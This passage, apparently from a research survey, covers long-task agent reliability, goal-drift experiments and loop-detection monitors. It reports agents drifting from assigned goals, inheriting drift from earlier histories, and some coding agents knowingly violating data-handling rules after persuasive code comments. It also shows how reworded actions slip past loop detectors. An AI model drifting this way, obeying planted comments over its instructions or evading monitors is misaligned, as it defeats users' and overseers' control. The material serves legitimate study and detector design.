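| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 120 minutes or more | 52.1% | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The paper's case for faster decay rests on two examples that aren't typical of the ten models. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of the short tasks. If long tasks have four times as many steps, it should solve 0.758⁴, or 33.0%, of the long ones, but it solved 22.2%. Mistral Nemo solved 12.1% of the medium tasks against a prediction of 28.6%. Under the same assumption about steps, eight of the ten models solved more of the long tasks than predicted. Mistral Nemo was one of them, solving 12.1% of the long tasks against a prediction of 8.2%. Mistral 24B solved 62.6% against a prediction of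 29.5%.

Scores stayed flat between long and very long tasks, which is even harder to reconcile with the claim, since a geometric or faster decline would have continued. Six of the ten models did better on the very long tasks than on the long ones. The most likely reason is that human time is a poor measure of how many steps an agent needs. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. Software scores kept falling, while document scores barely changed.

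Persistent errors can't explain a success rate below pᵀ, because geometric decay already treats the first error as fatal. They only make an agent worse than one that recovers. If the overall error rate stays the same, clustering the errors raises the success rate, because more runs have no errors at all. For example, suppose each step has a 1% chance of an error, but every run has either no errors or an error at every step. Then 99% of runs succeed at any length, compared with 37% of 100-step runs when errors are independent.

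Khanal and colleagues also report that the share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before the first subtask was complete rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. This supports the view that long tasks are harder from the start more than the view that errors persist. Some failures may also be false aborts, because the harness stopped any run that used up its steps or tokens, or that repeated the same call three times within six steps.

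### The same steps in a longer task

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from the evaluation organization METR, defines an agent's time horizon as how long humans take on tasks that the agent completes half the time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed that the hazard, the rate at which agents that haven't yet failed do so, is constant per minute of human working time, which would make the time horizon a half-life. The 50% horizon should then be 3.1 times (ln 0.5 / ln 0.8) as long as the 80% horizon, but METR found that it was four to six times as long. These results compare different tasks, so they can't show how the hazard changes within one.

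Success therefore falls more slowly on long tasks than a half-life implies. Agents may become more reliable as they work, but a mix of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing at each step on half its tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. Its average success rate drops by about 4.6% per step over the first ten steps, but only about 1% per step between steps 50 and 100, because by then nearly all the surviving runs are on easy tasks. Zhao proves that the hazard within each task could be constant or even rising when success follows the curve that METR fits and the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon.

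Running the same calculation at two lengths avoids this problem. In Zhao's first experiment, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 when the task continued to step 48. On the first 48 steps, gpt-oss-20b did 31.5 points worse in a 96-step task than in a 48-step task. A longer task can therefore lower the success rate both by adding steps and by making the shared steps harder.

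The experiment is also better evidence of a rising hazard than Mittal's averages. Qwen3-8B's rate of completing all 48 steps correctly was about 50 points lower than it would have been if errors had been no more likely in the second half than in the first. When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24, its error rate fell to that of a short task. Splitting up long work may therefore help, provided that something checks the value passed between parts. But the experiment tested two small models doing arithmetic without tools, so the size of the effect may be quite different for coding agents.

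Success rates also drop suddenly in experiments where agents use tools. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on web, operating-system, database and simulated robot tasks, lengthened by adding subtasks. Success rates held steady or declined gently at first, then fell sharply. The drop came after very few added subtasks on the web but much later in operating-system and database work, so no single number of steps marks the point where agents become unreliable.

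### Measuring goal drift

An agent can also carry out every step correctly and still fail because the steps serve a different goal. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured this in a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which holds standing instructions at the start of the context, gave the agent one goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. At each step, which represented three months, the agent received new prices and could buy or sell stocks. Some stocks served its goal, and the others served a competing one, such as profit.

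In one setting, the agent received emails and news articles that put pressure on it to pursue the competing goal but contained no instruction to switch. In another, the system prompt instructed the agent to pursue profit temporarily so that it could cut emissions later. The agent had to notice when the fund reached a set size and then return to its main goal. A third setting combined the two.

The researchers scored each test run against a baseline run that had neither pressure nor a temporary goal. Let φ be the share of the available budget that the agent invested in stocks serving its assigned goal. Let ψ be the share of its final portfolio in stocks serving the temporary goal. The two scores are

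drift through action = max(0, φ in the baseline − φ in the test)

drift through inaction = max(0, ψ in the test − ψ in the baseline)

If the agent puts 80% of its budget into goal-aligned stocks in the baseline and 60% in the test, its drift through action is 0.2. If high-profit stocks make up 5% of its final portfolio in the baseline and 35% in the test, its drift through inaction is 0.3. Both scores range from 0 to 1. Because they can't be negative, random differences between runs raise the average, so small positive scores are weak evidence of drift.

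The study tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs per condition. After 30 steps of pressure, drift through action ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the assigned goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most from the profit goal. A firmer prompt, with instructions to treat the assigned goal as the agent's "one and only" and ignore the other, nearly eliminated the drift.

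The firmer prompt did not prevent drift when the agent had to switch goals. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps with the temporary goal, and longer temporary phases increased drift in every model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted least. It showed no drift through action in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens with the temporary goal, and slight drift through inaction in the hardest conditions. Across the models, drift scores were consistently higher for inaction than for action, so agents more often kept the wrong stocks than bought new ones.

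### Why agents drift

Arike and colleagues first tested whether agents drift because their instructions are far back in the context. They replaced the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. With one exception, drift scores were substantially lower than after a real temporary phase, so context length explains little of this drift.

Arike and colleagues favor another explanation, pattern-matching, in which an agent that has bought profitable stocks for many steps continues the pattern in its history. To test this, they kept the user's messages from the temporary phase but replaced the agent's replies and tool calls with random strings. Drift scores rose with the number of these examples, and models that had drifted more in the original experiment tended to score higher in this test too. Most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and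 they call the evidence suggestive. The test is also flawed because an agent that copies random strings can't call its tools, so it receives the maximum drift score without having adopted another goal.

The running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues is stronger evidence that models imitate their own history, because it changed the history's contents while keeping its length the same. If an agent's first steps served its goal, imitating them can keep it working toward that goal, as long as the goal doesn't change. Imitation becomes a problem when the agent has to do something that its history doesn't show.

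### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the investment simulation with newer models. Their score depends on the agent's holdings at the current step, so an agent that corrects itself can return to zero:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M) / B

A is the money in stocks that serve the goal, M is the money in stocks that work against it, and B is the total budget. The score is 0 when all the money serves the goal and 1 when all of it works against the goal.

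With a firm profit goal, the newer models showed no drift during 30 steps of pressure apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then gave them the history of a GPT-4o-mini run that had drifted and let them continue for ten steps. In two further tests, they took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had pursued a temporary goal for 16 or 32 steps and then worked for ten more. In a final test, each model continued from its own history, but the researchers had rewritten the system prompt to reverse the goal. The middle columns show whether the model consistently returned to zero drift:

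| Model | After pressure | After 16 steps with a temporary goal | After 32 steps with a temporary goal | Adopted its own reversed goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | No | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | No | No | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | No | No | No |
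| Qwen3-235B | No | No | No | No |

Models marked "no" behaved in quite different ways. After the takeover under pressure, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning generally drifted further. After the temporary goals, most models recognized the right goal and invested new money to match it, but didn't sell the stocks they had inherited. An unclear instruction, rather than a lost goal, could explain this. GPT-5-mini recovered after pressure only when the prompt specified that the budget included existing holdings. That clarification made little difference to most of the other models, so the unclear instruction doesn't explain all of the drift.

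The takeover under pressure also relies on a single GPT-4o-mini history. Agents recovered better in a second environment, where they managed the queue of a simulated emergency room and had to put insured patients first despite pressure to put the sickest first. There, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably after a takeover under pressure.

These results matter for any harness that passes one agent's history to another, whether to divide the work or to switch to a stronger model. The second agent may take the earlier actions as a guide to its task, even when its instructions contradict them. Tests that start each model with a clean history would miss this weakness, and tests of which conflicting instruction a model follows don't reliably reveal it. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt over a contrary user message more often than most of the other models, yet it was among the most prone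 to inherited drift.

### Constraints that coding agents abandon

Agents give up some instructions more readily than others. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 consecutive feature requests, along with a standing instruction that favored one value over another. In some runs, comments in the code, ranging from a colleague's casual tip to a notice about a privacy audit, argued for the opposite value. They tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, with ten runs per condition.

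When told to skip repeated authentication checks for speed while comments argued for security, GPT-5 mini's violations rose from 0% at the start to 100% by the ninth request. Haiku 4.5 rarely violated this instruction, and Grok did so in only one of ten runs, but on every request in that run. When told to export user data without anonymizing it, GPT-5 mini always complied if there were no comments but violated the instruction in nearly every step if there were. Haiku 4.5 also drifted considerably. Both models increasingly refused to write test passwords into the code when comments warned against it.

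The models followed the reverse instructions much more reliably. GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 almost never stopped anonymizing data when comments argued that the raw data was more useful. Grok, however, knowingly exported personal data despite a rule that allowed no exceptions, and cited the comments as its reason.

Saebo and colleagues conclude that drift depends on the model's own values, on pressure and on the length of the history. The evidence for the first two factors is good. The effect of length is harder to isolate, because the agent also encountered more hostile comments as the run went on. In runs without comments, violations rose over time mainly for the password rule, and a language model acting as judge didn't classify those violations as deliberate.

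Some of what the study counts as drift might be reasonable caution. An agent that finds a notice from auditors forbidding the export of raw data has reason to doubt its instructions. But a comment in a file has less authority than a standing instruction, and anyone who can edit the code can add a comment.

### Drifting without looping, looping without drifting

An agent loops when it repeats its earlier actions and drifts when it departs from the task it was given, so either can happen without the other. Wang and colleagues give examples of both. A shopping agent filters for new products but, after going through many pages, puts a refurbished one in the cart. It has lost a constraint without repeating anything. Another web agent keeps clicking an element after seeing the click fail, so it makes no progress even though it is still pursuing the right goal.

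In the investment simulation, an agent that has drifted buys different stocks at different prices every quarter, so a count of repeated calls would be zero. Measures based only on the pattern of tool calls, such as the meltdown measure of Khanal and colleagues, would also miss the drift. The harness has to compare what the agent is doing with the original goal, not just with its recent behavior, because an agent that has drifted may be perfectly consistent with its last 30 steps.

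A poor final result doesn't show which failure occurred, either. In Vending-Bench, which Backlund and Petersson introduced in 2025, an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business. As Menon and colleagues describe the results, even capable models could fail catastrophically in runs of more than 20 million tokens, and performance varied widely between models. An agent might lose money because it has stopped trying to make a profit, keeps repeating a failed order, or never corrected an early mistake. The trajectory can help tell these causes apart.

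## Detecting loops and reversals from the trajectory

A harness already stores every call an agent makes and every result, so it can check for loops and reversals after each step. The simplest detectors compare only the agent's calls with its earlier calls. Others compare results, files or test scores, and can find reversals that comparing calls misses.

### Matching calls and errors

The most basic detector flags a call that appears too often among the agent's recent calls. Vstorm's *Stuck Loop Detection*, the documentation for an agent library, describes a version that triggers when an agent calls the same tool with the same arguments three times in a row. By default it prompts the agent to try a different approach, but developers can make it end the run instead. Khanal and colleagues used a harness that ended a run if the same call appeared three times within six steps, even with other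 calls in between. Neither rule takes the results of the calls into account, so an agent that reruns a test after every edit can trigger the second rule while making good progress.

OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, also compares results. Khan and Khan (2026), in *The cognitive companion*, call its stuck detector the state of the art among the detectors in widely used agent frameworks. It is on by default, covers everything since the user's last message, and looks for five patterns:

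| Pattern | Threshold |
|---|---|
| The same action gives the same result | 4 times |
| The same action gives an error | 3 times |
| The agent sends messages without making progress | 3 in a row |
| Two action-result pairs alternate | 6 cycles |
| The history no longer fits the context window | Repeated errors |

When the detector finds a pattern, it marks the run as stuck, and the harness can then stop the agent or try to correct it. In the documentation's example, a user asks the agent to list a folder five times in a row, and the detector flags the run after the fourth listing. Strictly speaking, this is a false alarm, since the agent was doing what the user had asked.

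OpenHands treats two actions as the same only if the tool, the content and the agent's written thought all match. A stuck agent that writes "Let me check again" before one call and "I'll verify this once more" before the next will get past the first rule. Ignoring the thought would fix this, but the agent could still get past the rule by repeating a command with an added option. The canonical form that Chen and colleagues use removes differences in formatting, but not added options.

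For agents that click on a screen, *CANDID* uses a coarser signature that combines the action type, the target coordinate if there is one, and the action's normalized text. Coarser signatures catch more rewordings but also match more actions that are actually different, which is a good reason to have a model confirm each match, as *CANDID* does.

Error detectors work similarly. The detector in *Same Model, Different Harness* uses fixed rules to find a failing command that the agent has repeated with the same result. The harness then points out the repetition and prompts the agent to do something else, without an extra model call. Such rules also flag a lot of ordinary debugging, as the profile of Claude Code showed.

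### Checking whether results change

OpenClaw, another widely used open-source agent, allows more repeated calls before it intervenes, according to its *Tool-loop detection* documentation. The harness keeps the last 30 calls and a hash of each result. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. Identical data always gives the same hash, and different data almost always gives a different one. By default, OpenClaw warns the agent when the same call has appeared 10 times. It blocks the call at 20, but only if the results have also been identical. Separate rules cover known polling tools and pairs of calls that alternate without progress.

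OpenClaw removes details such as the duration and process number from a command's result before hashing it. These differ every time, so leaving them in would make every result look new.

Because the stored history is limited to 30 calls, the ordinary repeat rule can't block an agent that cycles through three different calls. Each call appears only ten times in the history, which is enough for a warning but not a block. With a cycle of four calls, each appears at most eight times, and the rule doesn't even warn.

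These detectors are off by default. The documentation recommends them for smaller models and describes them as rarely necessary for flagship ones. A second guard, on by default, ends the run if the agent makes the same call and gets the same result three times right after the harness has compressed an overflowing history. A strict rule is sensible there, given how much compression raised loop rates in several models. But the guard is active for only three attempts, so it misses loops that begin later.

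### Tracking files, edits and tests

To detect when an agent undoes its own work, the harness can hash the project's files after each step and compare the result with the earlier hashes. A match means the agent has returned the files to an earlier version. The overhead is manageable, and the harness in *StagedWorkspace* (2026) already rescans its files after every batch of changes. *TIDE* uses the same kind of lookup on the state of the whole environment to find the cycles used to calculate its loop ratio.

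Hashing the files is also simpler than working out their state from the agent's commands. When Gupta and colleagues reconstructed the state of the code after each edit, they had to handle the text editor's undo command, Git commands that restore one file, and Git commands that restore every file. Comparing file hashes detects a reversal made in any of these ways, or by retyping the old code.

Adding a single comment changes a hash of the agent's files, so removing comments and standardizing the formatting before hashing makes matching more robust. The hash must also exclude logs and other temporary files, or no two states will ever match. It doesn't cover changes outside the files, such as a sent email. A single return to an earlier version may also mean only that the agent sensibly abandoned a failed experiment.

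Another detector counts how often the agent edits the same function or block of lines. This works even if the agent writes the code differently each time. But like the recurrence signal in the refactoring study, it doesn't distinguish oscillation from steady improvement.

The most direct check is whether the agent's test scores are improving. The harness records the best score so far and raises an alarm after a set number of test runs without a new best. Of the detectors in this section, only this one would reliably catch an agent that stalls without repeating itself. However, it needs tests that reflect the task, and it can interrupt an agent whose correct but incomplete fix has temporarily broken something else.

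*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) presents LivePlan, a monitor that uses the agent's pattern of work in place of a score. LivePlan represents a run as a graph with one node for each distinct action. It counts a return to an earlier node as a revisit and repeated cycles as oscillation. It also sorts steps into phases, such as searching the code or editing it, and flags any run that spends more than seven steps in a row in one phase.

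The researchers based the number seven on runs without the monitor. The longest stretch in one phase averaged 5.64 steps in runs that solved the task and 7.61 in runs that didn't. With averages that close, many successful runs probably go past seven. LivePlan's signals overall are also common in successful runs. At least one appeared in 78% of unmonitored runs on SWE-bench Verified, and the three agents solved 50% of those tasks on average. Even if every failed run contained a signal, more than half of the successful ones must have too.

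That would make LivePlan a bad rule for ending runs, but Liu and colleagues use it to decide when to give advice, where a false alarm does much less harm. On the Python tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, fixed messages raised the share of tasks solved by 1.7 to 5.8 percentage points, depending on the agent, and advice from a stronger model raised it by 5.5 to 15.2 points. Consulting the same stronger model every five steps, without the monitor, raised it by 2.0 to 13.0 points. Using the monitor to time the advice therefore added two to five points for each agent, and most of the remaining gain came from the stronger model.

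The gains were more than a third smaller on tasks where two unmonitored runs had given the same outcome, though Liu and colleagues describe these smaller gains as comparable to the full results. Some drop is expected because this subset leaves out many borderline tasks, where advice is most likely to make a difference.

### One run, many detectors

The date function from earlier is a good test of these rules. Test A needs the month first, test B needs the day first, and the agent keeps switching between the two:

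| Step | Action | Result | File version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the date function | Code | Day first |
| 2 | Run the tests | A fails | Day first |
| 3 | Edit the function | Saved | Month first |
| 4 | Run the tests | B fails | Month first |
| 5 | Edit the function | Saved | Day first |
| 6 | Run the tests | A fails | Day first |
| 7 | Edit the function | Saved | Month first |
| 8 | Run the tests | B fails | Month first |
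| 9 | Edit the function | Saved | Day first |
| 10 | Run the tests | A fails | Day first |
| 11 | Edit the function | Saved | Month first |
| 12 | Run the tests | B fails | Month first |

Step 5 goes back to a version that has already failed, but undoing a failed change is reasonable. Step 7 is the first clearly wasted edit, because it repeats that failed change. Now suppose there is a second, reworded run, in which the agent does the same things but adds a new comment with each edit and uses a different option each time it runs the tests. This is when each rule would first raise an alarm:

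| Rule | Original run | Reworded run |
|---|---|---|
| Same call three times in a row | Never | Never |
| Same call three times within six steps | Step 6 | Never |
| Same call ten times in the last 30 | Never | Never |
| Same action and result four times | Never | Never |
| Two action-result pairs alternate | Never | Never |
| Same test failure three times | Step 10 | Step 10 |
| Second return to an earlier file version | Step 7 | Never |
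| Third edit to the same function | Step 7 | Step 7 |
| More than seven steps in a row in one phase | Never | Never |
| Three test runs in a row without a new best | Step 8 | Step 8 |
| Four different tools within five calls | Never | Never |

None of the repetition patterns from OpenHands appears in either run. The rule for alternating pairs misses the loop because the agent is cycling through four action-result pairs: the month-first edit, B failing, the day-first edit and A failing. Rules that need identical calls in a row also miss it, because an edit separates each test run from the next. If the original run continued, OpenClaw would warn the agent at step 20, when it ran the tests for the tenth time.

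The rule that fires at step 6 is early, but it is right only by luck, because it would have stopped any agent that ran the tests, made two edits and tested each one. The file-hash rule ignores the first return to an earlier file state, at step 5, and fires on the second, at step 7. However, a new comment changes the hash, so the rule misses the return unless the harness strips comments before hashing.

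A better alarm would require both a third edit to the same function and three test runs without a new best score. It would fire at step 8 in both runs. It would not fire for an agent that keeps editing one function while its test score rises.

A model acting as judge may not do better. Li and colleagues give their judge a digest of the last 24 actions, with commands, file names and error signatures but no file contents. They instruct the judge to let the agent continue if it sees any sign of progress, and they count "changing failures" as one. In the date run, the failures change from A to B and back again, so the judge could mistake the loop for progress.

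### Two kinds of entropy

Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over a set of options. If option i has probability pᵢ, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Shannon entropy, measured in bits, is 0 when one option is certain, 1 when two options are equally likely and 2 when four are. Two detectors use it, but one treats a rise as the warning sign and the other a fall.

Khanal and colleagues calculate the entropy of an agent's tool use over each window of five calls, based on the share of calls that went to each tool. They define a meltdown as the first point where the entropy is above 1.711 bits and higher than it was five steps earlier. They interpret this as a change from coherent work to disorganized behavior.

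With five calls, the entropy can take only a few values. Two calls to one tool, two to another and one to a third give 1.52 bits, while two calls to one tool and one each to three others give 1.92. The threshold falls between them, so the rule is equivalent to checking whether the agent has used at least four different tools in five calls. An agent working in an orderly way meets that condition when it searches for a file, reads it, edits it and runs a test.

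This probably explains what Khanal and colleagues call a paradox. On the longest tasks, the rule detected meltdowns in 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's, yet these two models had the best scores on those tasks. No other model exceeded 4%. Khanal and colleagues suggest that strong models try ambitious strategies that sometimes spiral into calling the same tool repeatedly with slightly different arguments. But the formula ignores arguments, so repeated calls to one tool lower the entropy rather than raise it. More likely, capable agents use a wider range of tools. The researchers recommend responding to an alarm by restarting the agent from saved progress instead of abandoning the task, which limits the harm from a false alarm.

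In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Duan, Shieh and colleagues measure how uncertain the model is about what to write next. They calculate the entropy of each action from the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens. A model that gives two options 50% each has an entropy of 1 bit, while one that gives them 99% and 1% has 0.08. In their agents, action entropy began to fall tens to hundreds of turns before the first loop, which agrees with *TIDE*'s finding that models spread their probability over fewer actions at looping steps. Their detector compares recent entropy values with a baseline from runs without loops, using the Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher or lower than those in another.

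Tool entropy and action entropy can disagree completely. An agent that keeps rereading one file has a tool entropy of 0, so the meltdown rule will never fire, but its action entropy should be low because each repeat is easy to predict. An agent that confidently repeats the same cycle of five tools has the highest possible tool entropy and a low action entropy. An agent that has lost track of its task and is trying tools almost at random would be high on both, so a detector that fires only when action entropy falls would miss it. In the date run, tool entropy peaks at 1.52 bits and then settles at 0.97 because the agent only edits and tests. Action entropy would probably fall as the cycle repeats, but calculating it requires the model's token probabilities, which some providers don't supply.

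Duan and colleagues also tried two ways of preventing loops. Sampling tokens more randomly when needed cut the loop rate of Qwen3-Coder-30B from 13.7% to 8.2%, and summarizing the history cut it to 9.6%. For Klear-8B, a smaller model, the rate fell from 26.7% to 22.9% with more random sampling and to 24.5% with summaries. The benefit from summaries is surprising because they increased looping in Chen and colleagues' experiments. A summary may help when it removes a long stretch of near-repeats that the model would otherwise continue.

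### Waiting that looks like a loop

Detectors that treat an unchanged result as a bad sign will fail when the task is to wait. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 such tasks on simulated websites, such as watching a stock until it reaches a certain price. In 20 of them the event never happens, and the agent succeeds only if it is still watching when the simulation ends. A harness that halted the agent for repeating itself would make it fail all 20.

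The agents had one of two waiting tools. The first, sleep, pauses for a chosen time, after which the agent looks at the page again. With the second, wait_for, the agent describes the event it is waiting for. The tool then compares the page's text with its starting state once a second, and consults a model only when something new appears. GPT-5.4 did better with wait_for:

| | sleep | wait_for |
|---|---|---|
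| Tasks completed | 68% | 75% |
| Success when the event never happens | 70% | 95% |
| Median number of tool calls | 19.5 | 6 |
| Median cost per task | $1.17 | $0.23 |
| Tasks completed when they last up to 40 minutes | 56% | 69% |
| Median cost when tasks last up to 40 minutes | $4.65 | $0.48 |

Agents with the sleep tool often paused for only five or ten seconds at a time, or not at all. GPT-5.4 also sometimes ended the task early, even though it had recognized that the event hadn't happened yet.

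*SentinelBench* suggests an easy way to avoid many false alarms from loop detectors, though it doesn't test the detectors themselves. If a tool handles the waiting, one long call replaces dozens of identical ones, and the harness can apply a stricter rule to the repeats that remain.

The threshold matters when the agent has to check for itself. The twenty-minute build from earlier gives nineteen identical "still running" replies. OpenHands would flag it after the fourth check if the agent's written thoughts also matched. OpenClaw, with its detectors turned on, would warn the agent after ten checks but wouldn't block it until the limit of 20, which a thirty-minute build would reach. If each reply includes the elapsed time, no two results match. OpenHands then detects no repeat, and OpenClaw's ordinary repeat rule can warn the agent but won't block it, even if the build has crashed and only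 the elapsed time is changing. A deadline based on how long the build normally takes would handle both cases better than counting replies.

### Which detectors have measured accuracy

The documentation for OpenHands, OpenClaw and Vstorm gives default thresholds for detectors, but not their precision (the share of alarms that are correct) or recall (the share of real problems found). *RADAgent* (2026), which describes an agent for processing genetic data, reports that a reminder to stop repeating a tool call fired 14 times in six sessions and ended the loop in 12 cases. This suggests that the reminder helps, but it doesn't show how many loops the detector missed.

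Two studies do measure precision and recall:

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sequences of calls | 30% | 88% |
| Similar outputs | 16% | 91% |
| Repeated sequences and similar outputs | 62% | 86% |
| Trained stuck monitor | 91% | 92% |

The first three rows come from *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications* (George, Ray and colleagues, 2025). They labeled 57 of 1,575 runs of a stock-market assistant as containing a bad cycle, meaning the agent hit its recursion limit or regenerated information it already had. One method flags runs in which some sequence of three or more calls appears unusually often. Another converts outputs into vectors and flags pairs that are very similar. This second method raised 267 false alarms, mainly because price histories for two different companies can look almost the same. The combined method checks the outputs only after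 it has found a repeated sequence.

The combination found about 49 of the 57 bad cycles, with about 30 false alarms. That is a big improvement on either method alone, but George and colleagues chose the thresholds that worked best on these same runs, so accuracy on new runs would probably be lower. They also analyzed finished runs, and a detector that has to decide halfway through a run has less information.

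The last row comes from *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026). Its stuck monitor is a small language model trained to classify the last few thoughts and actions of an agent that operates a computer through its screen. A stronger model provided the labels, so the figures measure how well the monitor reproduces that model's judgment. The researchers also discarded examples that received different labels when labeled repeatedly, which probably removed many of the hardest cases.

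The 91% precision also depends on how often the agent was stuck. The monitor's accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 36% of the test examples were labeled as stuck and the monitor raised a false alarm on about 5% of the others. If only 3.6% of examples were stuck, which is the share of bad cycles in George and colleagues' data, the same monitor's precision would be about 40%. A larger share of a detector's alarms should therefore be false when it monitors a stronger agent, which gets stuck less often.

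### Detecting goal drift during a run

The repetition rules cannot detect an agent that has moved on to the wrong task. *Wink* (2026) reviewed hundreds of coding runs that users had marked with a "Dislike" and made departure from the user's request one of its three main classes of misbehavior. Infinite loops were only part of another class. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that drift is hard to catch in real time because it builds up gradually from actions that each look plausible. Its method uses reinforcement learning to train a separate steering agent that detects and corrects drift during the run.

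*AgentTether* (2026) converts each action and the goal into vectors and measures how far apart their meanings are. The permitted distance depends on the risk, so a destructive action triggers an alarm at a smaller distance than one that only gathers information. For high-risk actions, a language model has to confirm the alarm. This should work well when an agent asked to fix a date function starts deleting customer records. It is less likely to catch an agent that replaces the date library throughout the project, since all those edits are about dates. It may also flag a necessary action, such as installing a missing compiler, that has little to do with dates on the surface.

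Wei and colleagues check for drift at milestones instead. A second small monitor, which also receives the task description, predicts when the agent has completed a meaningful part of the task. A stronger model then examines the actions since the last milestone, along with screenshots from before and after, and judges whether the result still matches what the user wanted. If it doesn't, the stronger model takes over.

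The milestone monitor had a precision of 59.4% and a recall of 64.9% at finding milestones, which doesn't measure how well the system detects drift. A false milestone causes one unnecessary check, but a missed one lets a drifting agent continue until the next milestone. With both monitors, the agent solved 58.2% of tasks on OSWorld and 58.8% on WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks. With checks by the strong model at fixed intervals instead, it solved 55.1% and 52.5% and cost more per task. The fixed-interval version also lacked the stuck monitor, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from checking at milestones.

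After a detector finds drift, the harness must also find when it began, because earlier work may be worth keeping. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) describes a method that searches backward through the trajectory until it reaches a run of steps that still served the goal. The method then lists everything the agent wrote or changed after that point, which may need to be undone.

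## Stopping a run that is likely to fail

A run that triggers a loop or drift alarm is in trouble, but stopping it may not be the right response, because the agent may still recover and any replacement run also costs money. Deciding whether to continue or replace the run requires estimating how likely it is to succeed from here, what success is worth and what the remaining steps will cost.

### The value of continuing

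Let p be the chance that the run succeeds if it continues, V the value of success and C the expected cost of the remaining steps. Continuing is worth pV − C on average and giving up is worth nothing, so the run should continue while

pV > C

Money already spent doesn't appear, because stopping won't bring it back.

Suppose a working date function is worth $40 to its owner. The agent has spent $6 so far and needs about $4 more to finish. With a 30% chance of success, continuing is worth 0.3 × 40 − 4 = $8. The break-even chance is 4/40, or 10%, so continuing is still worthwhile if a loop alarm lowers the estimate from 30% to 15%.

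There may be better options than either. Say a fresh run would cost $9 and succeed half the time, and a stronger model would cost $25 and succeed 80% of the time:

| Option | Value if the fix is worth $40 | Value if the fix is worth $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Give up | $0 | $0 |
| Continue | $8 | $26 |
| Restart the same agent | $11 | $41 |
| Switch to the stronger model | $7 | $55 |

For the $40 fix, the option to restart raises the chance of success needed to justify continuing from 10% to 37.5%, because continuing must now be worth more than the $11 expected from restarting, rather than just more than zero.

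The expected cost of each option includes the damage it might do. If the agent is working on a live booking system, and further edits carry a 5% chance of corrupting reservations at a cost of $500, the expected damage is $25. Continuing the $40 fix is then worth −$17, and restarting or switching models on the same live system is also expected to lose money. Even a 1.6% chance of that damage would cancel the $8 gain from continuing. If the agent works on a private copy of the code, this risk disappears and restarting is again the best option. Stopping can also do damage. If the agent has converted half the reservations to a new date format and leaving them that way would cost $60, finishing the job is better than stopping, unless someone can restore a backup for less than $17.

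The simple rule also leaves out the option of deciding later. Suppose p has fallen to 8%, below the break-even. A test costing $0.50 would show whether the agent's current idea is sound. There is a 20% chance that it is, in which case p rises to 40%. Otherwise p falls to zero. Running the test and continuing only if the idea is sound is worth 0.2 × (16 − 4) − 0.5 = $1.90, so the agent should run it.

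*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes when to stop a model that is reasoning through a math problem. Its rule stops the model as soon as the expected value of continuing falls below the value of a fallback, such as a stronger model. The paper proves that, with perfect estimates, this rule does at least as well on average as never stopping. It can still do worse than a rule that waits, when an attempt that looks bad now would have recovered.

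### Restarting and changing course

When the total budget is fixed, a restarted run can use only what remains. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) shows that, if restarting adds no overhead, an agent should restart exactly when a fresh attempt is more likely than the current one to finish within the remaining budget. It also proves that no fixed cutoff is best for every task. Suppose an agent has 60 steps and a 30% chance of finishing in each 20-step attempt. Three independent attempts give it a 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, chance of finishing. That is better than a single 60-step attempt with a 50% chance of success, but worse than one with a 75% chance.

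Repeated attempts are rarely that independent. If the 30% is an average of a 60% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the others, three attempts at each task solve only 47% of the tasks.

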